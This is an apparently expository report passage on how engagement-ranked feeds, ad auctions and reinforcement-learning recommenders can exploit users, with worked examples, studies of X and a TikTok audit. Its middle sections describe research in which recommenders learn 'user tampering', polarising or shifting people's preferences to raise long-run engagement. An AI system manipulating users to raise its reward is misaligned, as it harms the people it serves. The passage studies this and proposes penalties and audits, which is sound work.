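The quarrel ranks higher under the first objective, and the lesson ranks higher under the second. The profile is the same in both cases, and every prediction may be accurate, but the objective determines how the system uses the profile. If the platform stopped counting predicted comments on the quarrel, as X's note describes for reply bait, the two videos would tie at 0.50.

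*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes the same distinction in X's code, between predicting a reaction and deciding how much that reaction is worth. The second is a judgement by the platform, which can easily change it. In the August release, X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, so a predicted reply went from counting 27 times as much as a predicted like to 10 times as much. A platform can't defend its ranking just by showing that its predictions are accurate, because the same predictions can produce different rankings under different weights.

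A shop must also choose how much price counts in its rankings. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) score each product as v − αp, where v is its estimated value to the user, p is its price and α sets how much the price counts. Suppose one lamp is worth €100 to a user and costs €80, while another is worth €90 and costs €50. With α = 0, the first lamp ranks higher, by 100 to 90. With α = 1, the second ranks higher, by 40 to 20, because it leaves the buyer better off, even though the estimate of the buyer's taste hasn't changed. Franck and Peitz warn that sellers may change their prices when the rule changes, so reordering products at today's prices can give the wrong answer about who would gain.

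Advertising gives platforms a reason to keep people entertained. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too vague to determine which of two posts should come next. But a system can predict clicks or viewing time for each post.

### How an advertisement finds its audience

Advertisers compete for space in the feed through an auction. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* describes Meta running one whenever a user opens either app, billions of times a day in total. The highest bid doesn't automatically win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula as:

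total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a particular user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, buy or apply. Google says the factors in its search auctions include the bid and the quality of the advertisement and its landing page, and that advertisers often pay less than they bid.

Suppose a lender bids €10 for each loan application. One user has a 0.2 per cent predicted chance of applying, so showing them the advertisement is worth 10 × 0.002 = €0.02. Another has a 2 per cent predicted chance, which makes it worth €0.20. If a rival advertisement is worth €0.05 for both users and the quality terms are equal, the loan advertisement wins only the second user's auction and is shown only to that user.

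The lender asked for applications, and the platform's prediction distinguished the two users without anyone naming a vulnerable group. If people in financial trouble apply for such loans more often, and their behaviour reflects that trouble, the auction will tend to result in them seeing the lender's advertisements.

An auditor who looks only at the advertiser's settings could miss this. Suppose the lender chose "all adults" in a town of 100,000, of whom 5,000 have a predicted response of 2 per cent and the rest 0.2 per cent. The system shows the advertisement only to the 5,000, although the settings look harmless. The auditor needs the delivery records, with the predicted response for each person who saw the advertisement, and some independent evidence of who was in debt. Without that evidence, the auditor can't rule out that the 5,000 were people who had been comparing mortgages.

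The bid also affects which loan a person sees. A lender offering a cheaper loan might earn less from each borrower and bid only €3. For the second user, its advertisement would be worth €0.06, which is more than the rival's but less than the expensive lender's €0.20. The profile would have identified someone who wants to borrow, but that person would see the expensive loan because its lender could pay the most for their application.

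The platform can change this outcome through the quality term. In the example, a penalty of more than €0.15 on the expensive loan would make it lose the second user's auction to the €0.05 rival. Investigators therefore have reason to ask how large the quality term is for credit advertising and how the platform calculates it.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking by engagement on Twitter (now X) gives people posts they would rather not see. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, all of whom used Twitter regularly and followed at least 50 accounts. They registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

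A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements. Each participant then rated the roughly twenty tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they recorded the emotions of the tweet's author and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological leaning, any hostility towards the political side they opposed, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

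The chronological feed is a baseline because it reflects whom a person has chosen to follow. Without it, a feed full of angry tweets might show only that the person follows angry accounts. The survey question separates the algorithm's choices from the person's taste for individual posts, since someone may follow an account but want only some of its posts.

The table shows the effect of engagement ranking relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers varied in the chronological feed. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

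| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
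| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Expressed sadness and anxiety also rose, by 0.22 and 0.23 SD. All these differences remained significant after correction for the 26 outcomes tested. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets separately, and its labels showed the same broad pattern in their content. The ranked feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The only prediction that failed was that those last three emotions would decrease.

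The last two rows of the table bear most directly on exploitation. Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, so engagement ranking did not generally fill feeds with unwanted material. Political tweets were the exception, because the algorithm selected angrier ones and people wanted them less. Milli and colleagues take this as support for the theory that engagement ranking exploits biases in human attention. The evidence shows a gap between behaviour and stated preference, but not that the system found a weakness in any individual's profile. A feed ranked by everyone's average response might also favour angry political tweets. To isolate the profile's effect, an assessor would need to compare a personalised engagement feed with one that used the same objective but no profile.

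Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement feed.

It also carried a trade-off, because the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. People who choose their own political posts may therefore get a more pleasant feed with fewer posts from the other side. A further variant, which broke ties in favour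 of tweets without hostility to the other side, greatly reduced hostile material without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

This third feed was exploratory, and nobody used it. About half of its tiny pool of posts came from the engagement algorithm, and the pool may have held too few civil posts by opponents to choose from, whereas a platform could search millions. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally. Fifty-three per cent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent in a 2020 national survey. They had to consider every tweet, though people normally scroll past many. The study measured reactions at one point in time, so it can't show whether seeing such posts for months changes the reader.

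### Does engagement track value?

Platforms can answer that people wouldn't keep returning to a feed they disliked. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order, and users in Milli's study had a small overall preference for ranked tweets. Platforms also say they already ask users what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to surveys about individual posts and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. If so, a company could serve stated preferences without losing users.

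Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) partly tested the first claim in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to identify the same values in their feeds. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each person's values and those the posts expressed. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts by accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm amplified from those posts.

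Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Among Democrats and Republicans respectively, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.22 for likes, 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts, and −0.07 and 0.06 for replies. The platforms' claim thus holds much better for likes than for replies, which X's earlier published formula weighted far more heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and the system sends them more, but they say this mechanism still needs a causal test.

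The evidence on replies is thin, because the engagement data contain only 961 actions by 149 people and replies make up 6.8 per cent of engagement. A replication found slightly positive amplification for Republicans (0.04) and again found negative amplification for Democrats (−0.20), so the mismatch may not apply to everyone. Someone who values tradition may also enjoy reading about other things. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, overstates the study's findings in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with, since the results for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

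A platform can truthfully say it uses surveys even if they hardly affect the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X reserves the twelfth position for an occasional survey, but that doesn't show how much the answers affect ranking. In the example of the quarrel and the cooking lesson, giving "worth my time" a weight of 1 instead of 2 leaves the quarrel ahead, by 1.20 to 1.10. The cooking lesson moves ahead only when the weight exceeds 1.25. An assessor should ask for the weight and for a comparison of real feeds with and without the survey term.

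Milli and colleagues explain that engagement still dominates partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks and so harder to predict. A platform may also hesitate to adopt an objective that shortens visits, since that could reduce its advertising revenue. They cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down the feed on Twitter did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. This suggests a platform may be able to demote at least that kind of material without losing much engagement.

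## Checking whether the system gains by changing what people want

X's formula scores each post for the viewer as they are now. A system rewarded for engagement over weeks or months has another way to raise its score, which is to change the viewer. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that results from what the system showed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the worry about such shifts to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It rests on three premises:

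1. What people see changes what they want.
2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so people who hold them engage more.
3. The system's reward covers a long enough period for that extra engagement to repay the cost of moving people.

If all three are true, a system that learns well will tend to move people towards the easy preferences. Improving the system could then make the problem worse, because a more capable system is more likely to find the shift in preferences that it gains from.

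### When a shift pays

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In a recommender, the state is what the system records about the user, mostly recent clicks and viewing. The action is the item or list it shows, and the reward is usually engagement. A discount factor, g, sets how much future reward counts. If g is 0.9, engagement tomorrow counts for 90 per cent of the same engagement today, and engagement in a week for 48 per cent. If g is 0, the system is myopic, meaning it counts only today's engagement.

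Suppose varied content earns 5 units of engagement a day from a certain user. Outrage earns only 4, but each day of it has a 0.2 chance of turning the user permanently into someone from whom it earns 8. The value of a strategy is its total discounted engagement:

varied content: 5 / (1 − g)

outrage: V = 4 + g(0.2 × 8 / (1 − g) + 0.8V)

The outrage formula adds today's 4 to the discounted value of tomorrow, when the user has either shifted or stayed the same. Outrage is worth more than varied content when g is above 0.625. At g = 0.9, outrage is worth 65.7 and varied content 50, so the system does best by showing outrage, even though it earns 1 less a day than varied content would until the user changes.

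A penalty of about 2.45 a day on the shifted state reverses the choice, because the 5.55 a day that the shifted user would still bring in no longer makes up for the days at 4. A longer horizon requires a larger penalty. At g = 0.99 it would have to be about 2.95, so a company that extended its horizon and kept the old penalty would restore the incentive to shift the user.

### What simulated systems learn to do

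Kasirzadeh and Evans call such behaviour user tampering and distinguish whether it is possible from whether it occurs. Tampering is possible when a recommendation can change the user's opinions and the changed opinions can raise the system's later rewards. It occurs if, in some situation, the trained system recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

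The test used simulated users, who each received 30 recommendations, every one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on research on social media, partisan users were assumed to become keener on their own side's content after seeing the opposing side's. A standard Q-learning algorithm first identified which side a user was on. It then showed mostly opposing content, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half collected clicks by showing content from the user's own side. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training, but not with the centrist user, since nothing it showed could polarise that user.

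A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best source so far, earned similar rewards. The system therefore gained little by polarising people, yet it repeatedly learned to do so in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, but it also suggests that a platform in this position could stop the tampering without losing much reward. They acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform.

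Someone could also deliberately reward a system for shifting what people want. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards for polarising simulated users and for depolarising them. Sparr states that the work is not meant to prove that anyone does this now or that current methods would allow it. In the worked example, a sponsor who paid 3 a day for each shifted user would create the same incentive even if engagement stayed at 5 after the shift. An assessor therefore has to check everything that enters the reward, including payments.

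### Estimating a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before deploying a recommender, companies forecast how it would shift people's preferences. This is difficult because logs contain the lists people saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences.

The researchers train a neural network on these histories to estimate what each user will prefer next. They assume a separate formula for how preferences lead to choices, in which users are more likely to pick items they find more engaging. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences, put through this formula, reproduce the choices people made. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a list, use the model to simulate which item the user picks, add the list and the choice to the history,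 and repeat. Running this simulation many times gives a forecast of where the preferences of a group of users would end up.

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" in users' preferences that they more or less trust, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. They don't try to define a good shift. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, the "natural shift", is the change that would happen if the user saw random lists, which approximates having no recommender.

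To measure a departure from a user's initial or natural preferences, the researchers take the items the user chose under the new recommender and calculate how engaging those items would have been under each set of preferences. The penalised version of the recommender is rewarded equally for these two scores and for the score under the user's current preferences, so it gains less from items that appeal only to the changed preferences.

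The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The training data came from 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each. Users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 degrees and especially around 270, so a recommender could get more engagement there. With random lists, users drifted towards 80 degrees. A long-horizon system with a discount factor (g) of 0.99 drove them to the opposite side of the circle, and a myopic system pushed them the same way less strongly.

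| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system earned 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalised system's high total is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

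These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would not have. The researchers therefore also trained long-horizon systems entirely inside the learned model. Judged by true preferences, the penalised system again had a much higher total, 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly but understated the damage, so an assessor should trust this kind of forecast more for comparing two recommenders than for deciding whether one is acceptable.

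The method also depends on the formula it assumes for how people choose. Estimates held up when the formula was somewhat wrong and got worse as the error grew. Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change what people want, and that real settings may differ.

### Narrowing without an incentive

A system can change what people want without gaining from the change. Suppose outrage had earned 5.5 a day from the start. A myopic system would show it to earn today's 5.5, and the user would still end up in the shifted state.

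Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a world where recommendations don't affect preferences distinguishes the two cases. In that world, a system that earns 4 from outrage would return to varied content, because it showed outrage only to cause the shift. A system that earns 5.5 would keep showing outrage. The two cases also need different remedies, because a shorter horizon removes the incentive to cause a shift but doesn't prevent one that is a side effect.

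In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analyse mathematically how a recommender can change users' interests as a side effect. In their simulation, each click changes the user's interest in an item by a small step, and ignoring the item changes it by the same step in the other direction. If clicks raise interest in the item, a user whose interest is 0 clicks half the time, so interest has no tendency to rise or fall. At 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so interest tends to keep growing. At −1, it tends to keep falling. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions of this sort, interest in an item goes to an extreme if the system keeps showing it for ever.

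Users' interests move to extremes even with random recommendations, though slowly. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, a system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the favourites pushed interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn from clicks. Accurate profiles can therefore speed up narrowing even when the system doesn't plan ahead.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows each one. This would help little if a person's interest is in a category, because someone drawn to outrage may respond to a thousand new outrage videos much as they would to the same video shown a thousand times.

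*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents people and items as vectors, as in matrix factorisation. A person's vector moves towards an item they consume and like, and away from one they consume and dislike. If the match between a user and an item starts at 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and the step size is 0.2, then by the paper's formula, showing that item ten times raises the match to 0.96. The match improves because the user has changed to fit the item, so rising prediction scores are poor evidence that a system has discovered what someone wanted all along.

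Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop with data from real services in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They argue that earlier simulations often relied on ratings, never retrained the recommender or tested only a few algorithms. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, then simulated two years with eight recommenders retrained every month. They also varied the share of choices that followed recommendations, from none to all.

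At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. Over time, though, each person's consumption became less varied at every level of reliance on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop narrows what people consume. However, consumption also became less varied when nobody followed recommendations, so the downward trend alone can't show that recommendations cause it. The rules for unaided choice may contribute, since they draw 40 per cent of the options from a person's own favourites and 40 per cent from items popular with everyone.

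Their comparison between levels of reliance is more informative about recommenders. On the Amazon data, moving from no reliance to full reliance on one algorithm raised an index of how unevenly purchases were spread across products from 0.71 to 0.95, where 1 is the most uneven. With three of the algorithms, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. On the music data, overlap rose by 15 per cent at most.

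Recommendations can favour popular tastes even if nobody's preferences change. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, considers a benevolent algorithm that has only a noisy signal of what each person likes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users prefer documentaries, the rest prefer comedies, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups. The signal will indicate documentaries for 80 documentary fans and 180 comedy fans. Comedy is still the better guess for each of these 260 users, so the algorithm shows comedies to all 1,000. Haupt proves that when the errors are symmetric like this, minority content never gets more than the minority's share of the population. If the signal is better at identifying the minority, minority content can get up to twice that share.

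A profile can also get stuck while the person stays the same, as happened with the distress score that no cooking video could lower. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes the benefits seen in a field experiment to the fresh, informative data that the intervention made the system collect, which corrected its mistaken estimates about users and improved later matches. An audit that finds a TikTok feed narrowing doesn't by itself show whether the user's tastes have changed, the profile is out of date or the system gains from a shift in those tastes.

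### Whether deployed systems look far enough ahead

Long-horizon recommenders are in use. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta and say that reinforcement learning has brought significant gains in practice. Those gains need not come from planning ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines a live video recommender whose engineers corrected for the old system's influence on the training logs. That correction nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the historical top ranks. A further correction, for feeds that show several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. Neither result isolates how recommendations change users over time.

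The more quickly people change, the shorter the planning horizon at which a system gains by changing them. With the engagement figures from the worked example and a daily chance p of a lasting shift, showing outrage becomes the better choice for the system once g exceeds 1 / (1 + 3p). The horizon in the table is 1 / (1 − g), which is roughly the number of days that count towards that choice.

| Daily chance of a lasting shift | Outrage pays once g exceeds | Rough horizon |
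|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 3 days |
| 0.02 | 0.943 | 18 days |
| 0.002 | 0.994 | 168 days |

A system that plans a week ahead could gain by creating a taste that forms in days, such as enthusiasm for a new series, but not by shifting a political outlook that takes months to change.

The main weights that X published in August all concern responses to the post itself, which suggests a short horizon. But a short horizon doesn't rule out an incentive to change what people want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an incentive can exist but stay hidden from a myopic learner, which doesn't account for the later effects of its actions. Changes to the training process can reveal the incentive to the learner.

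Krueger and colleagues trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In a simulated recommender, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with this replacement step than without it, although the learners were still trained to predict clicks.

A company may run such a loop without calling it one. If its engineers try several sets of weights and keep the one that brings the most people back after a month, they are selecting for effects over that month, which can include changes in what people want. This is true even if every version ranks items by immediate response. An assessor should therefore ask how the company chooses between versions, as well as what each version optimises.

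Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in small tests but failed in the simulated recommender. They also note that a system can improve its accuracy by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The average tastes of a platform's users would then change even if no individual's tastes did. An assessor therefore has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

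### Whether simulated users resemble people

The models differ even on the direction in which people move. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a left-wing user who reads a right-wing article and dislikes it moves further left, whereas in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), opening the article moves the user to the right. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar content, which would make a narrow feed earn less over time.

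People may also resist a recommender's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh criticise earlier models for assuming that every recommendation influences the user. Their simulated user clicks less often after noticing that their opinion has drifted too far from where it started, which limits the drift. Friends who keep clicking can still pass on the feed's influence. The model assumes that people notice the drift and know their original opinion, so the result is less reassuring about gradual influence that they don't notice.

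When these users stop clicking, they move back toward their original opinions, whereas in the worked example the shift was permanent. If a shifted user had a 0.5 chance each day of changing back, outrage would be worth 49.9 at g = 0.9, just under the 50 from varied content, so the system would no longer have an incentive to shift users.

Some preferences are probably easier to change than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research and reports that choosing something changes how much people value it mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A new listener's taste in jazz may therefore be easier to change than a committed voter's party loyalty. Only experiments on real users can show how far and how fast a feed changes either preference.

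It is also unclear how much more engagement the supposedly easy preferences bring. Carroll and colleagues suggest that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones, and that some tastes have more content to serve them. To test this, a platform would need to check whether the same person's engagement rises after their preferences shift. Checking whether people with narrow interests spend more time on the platform wouldn't be enough, because heavy use might have narrowed their interests.

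### Who decides which shift is safe

A random feed isn't neutral, although Carroll and colleagues treat it as neutral when they define natural shift. Jiang and colleagues found that random recommendations can also drive interests to extremes, and the contents of a random feed depend on the catalogue. If half the videos on a platform promoted gambling, a user's growing taste for gambling would count as natural.

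Holding people to their initial preferences avoids that problem but treats all learning as a departure from them. Dean and Morgenstern design an algorithm that does this by recommending a mix of items whose effects on preferences roughly cancel out. It needs a sufficiently varied catalogue and a good estimate of the user's initial preferences. It would also have worked against the journalist who came to understand her sexuality partly through Netflix and Spotify, and it would not help someone who joined a platform at the worst point of a depression. Carroll and colleagues themselves do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

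Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in education or helping people stop smoking. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits, such as how much it may shift the person's preferences and how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back. The proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiment. It also measures dissatisfaction by the preferences the person ends up with, so the user in the worked example, whose preferences have shifted, might be delighted with a feed full of outrage. The limit on how much preferences may shift, which somebody has to set, would have to rule out that case.

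A stricter rule comes from later work by Carroll and colleagues, summarised by Kanwal and Tran. Under this rule, a system is acceptable only if its result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. The shift to outrage would fail if it was worse than no feed at all according to the user's original preferences. But doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often be the recommended choice under this rule.

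The company that trains the recommender also chooses the safe shifts and how heavily to penalise departures from them. A regulator could require it to commit to these choices before testing and to report results separately for initial, natural and later preferences. A shift that looks bad by all three standards is much harder to defend than one that looks bad only when compared with a random feed.

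## Auditing feeds for exploitation of vulnerable users

A simulation can show that a system would benefit from changing people, but finding out what a platform shows vulnerable users requires testing the platform itself. Outsiders can do this without access to the code through a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts with controlled behaviour and record what the platform shows them. If two groups of accounts differ in only one way, a consistent difference between their feeds is good evidence that the platform responds to that factor.

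### How to run an outside audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app sends more distressing material to people who linger on it.

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "The app exploits depressed people" is too vague. A testable version is that accounts which watch distressing videos to the end will, after a week, get at least twice the share of them that matched accounts get.
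2. Create matched accounts with the same declared age, country, language and type of device, and no history. Keep each on its own device profile, so that the platform doesn't link them.
3. Vary one signal, such as viewing time. If one group also presses "like", the auditor can't tell which behaviour changed the feed.
4. Record every item in order, with the time, the caption and a copy of the video, because the platform may later delete it.
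5. Classify the items by rules written beforehand, without knowing which account received them.
6. Check the classifier against people's judgements of a random sample.
7. Compare accounts rather than single videos.

The same pairing works for advertising, where researchers have compared accounts registered as minors with accounts registered as adults.

An account that gets 280 videos in a week counts as only one independent observation, because each video depends on how the account responded to earlier ones. Two accounts that behave identically will also get somewhat different feeds, so each group needs several accounts. Ten accounts can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so chance alone would give all five accounts that lingered more distressing videos than any of the other five once in 252 times.

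The classifier's mistakes affect the result in a predictable way:

measured share = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share of distressing videos, r is the proportion of those that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of other videos that it flags by mistake. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the audit measures 42 per cent for a feed in which 40 per cent of videos are distressing, and 10 per cent for a feed with none. The classifier's mistakes shrink the gap between the feeds from 40 points to 32 and make the second feed appear to contain distressing videos. An audit with an imperfect classifier can therefore correctly find that one feed has more distressing videos than another while misstating the share in each.

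### Artificial accounts, volunteers and company records

Artificial accounts give the cleanest comparison, but they don't grieve, owe money or reconsider their choices, so they can support only the second condition for exploitation, that the profile changes what the person sees. They are also usually new, whereas the people an auditor worries about may have used the app for years.

Volunteers can donate their real histories by exporting them or by installing a recorder, such as the browser extension that Milli and colleagues used on Twitter. A volunteer can tell the auditor that she was recently bereaved and would rather not have seen the videos she was shown, which bears on the first and fourth conditions. But the auditor can't compare her feed with that of a matched user who behaved differently, so if it is full of videos about grief, she may have searched for them. People in crisis are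 also probably among the least likely to volunteer.

Someone with internal access can rerun the ranking with one event removed, or use the company's own randomised experiments on millions of users. This internal evidence is the best available on the second condition and, if the company also surveyed the participants, could be the best on whether the feed changed them. Its weakness is that the company decided what to measure and which records to keep. A regulator can combine the methods by using artificial accounts to find a pattern, company experiments to measure it in real users, and volunteers to find out whether those users mind.

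### The UCLA audit of TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok's main feed, For You, distinguishes someone who expresses distress from someone who looks for help. The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos.

On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the results and never searched again. It then scrolled through 40 feed videos a day, following one of three viewing patterns. Each combination of search and viewing pattern had five accounts.

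Each video played for about seven seconds while the language model GPT-4o-mini judged from a screenshot whether it was about mental health. Engaged accounts then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped other videos. Avoidant accounts did the reverse, and passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone.

The model later labelled the mental health videos as potentially supportive, such as professional advice, or potentially harmful. The harmful category included suicide and self-harm, but milder content was more common, such as misinformation, amateur diagnosis and "good vibes only" messages that dismiss real distress. The table shows averages over the week.

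| Viewing pattern | First-day search | Mental health, all videos | Potentially harmful, all videos | Potentially harmful, feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% | 16.3% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

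Viewing time affected the amount of mental health content far more than the search did. All the accounts saw similar amounts on the first day. The engaged accounts' share then rose for several days before levelling off, while the other accounts' share fell sharply on the second day and stayed low. Among engaged accounts, the wording of the search did not affect the amount. Jamie and colleagues suggest that the distress and help phrases lie close together in the system's embedding space, so TikTok treats them as one interest.

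It is less clear whether searching for help led to a safer mix. Jamie and colleagues report that engaged accounts that had searched for help got more supportive and less harmful material, and the figures for all videos match this. But the figures for the feed alone show slightly more harmful material after a help search. The two sets of figures can't both be right. About 40 of every 42 videos came from the feed, so if 42 per cent of feed videos were harmful, the share among all videos could not be as low as 27 or 18 per cent.

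The classifier's errors are another limitation. To check its labels, one person independently labelled 100 videos, about 1 per cent of the collection. On the F1 measure of accuracy, the model scored 77 per cent for recognising mental health content, 65 per cent for potentially harmful content and 64 per cent for supportive content. It found every mental health video in the sample, but only 63 per cent of the videos it flagged were about mental health. Jamie and colleagues had told it to include a video when in doubt. They argue that errors matter less when all groups go through the same process, which is reasonable for the large difference between engaged and avoidant accounts.

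The finding that avoidance never brings exposure to zero is in doubt, because the model's errors could account for the remaining exposure. The model flagged 25 per cent of all videos. If 63 per cent of those flags were correct, it wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the videos that had nothing to do with mental health. A feed with no mental health content would therefore appear to contain 11 per cent, the same share recorded for the avoidant accounts that searched for help. By the same calculation, the engaged accounts' share falls from 45 per cent to about 39. These corrections are rough, since the sample was small and the error rate may vary between feeds, but they don't overturn the main result.

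Jamie and colleagues attribute that residual exposure to the lasting effect of the first day's search. The audit cannot show this, because every account in it searched for something related to mental health. New users may see some of this material simply because it is popular.

They also found that at least 98.5 per cent of daily sessions included a potentially harmful video within the first 40. But if each video independently had an 8 per cent chance of being flagged, 96 per cent of sessions would include at least one flagged video. A measure that counts any exposure can therefore hardly distinguish a mostly harmless feed from one filled with potentially harmful videos.

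The audit may also understate how well avoidance works, because a real person who wanted to avoid a subject would probably swipe away in less than seven seconds. It used four search phrases and new accounts over a single week, so it can't represent a long-established profile. Jamie and colleagues cite Mosnar and colleagues' finding that earlier TikTok audits reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly, so the percentages from January may no longer describe the app.

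The audit gives good evidence that lingering on mental health videos quickly brings more of them, but it doesn't show that TikTok had identified a vulnerable person.

Amnesty International has audited TikTok's feed with accounts posing as children. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that such an account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok has repeatedly disputed these findings and points to its content rules and user tools. The finding describes some cases, and an assessor would still need to know how often feeds change this quickly.

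### The European Commission's case

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms. The law requires them to assess and effectively reduce the risks that their design creates, including the design of their recommender systems. In 2026 the Commission reached several preliminary findings against TikTok. These are formal accusations that the company can answer before any decision.

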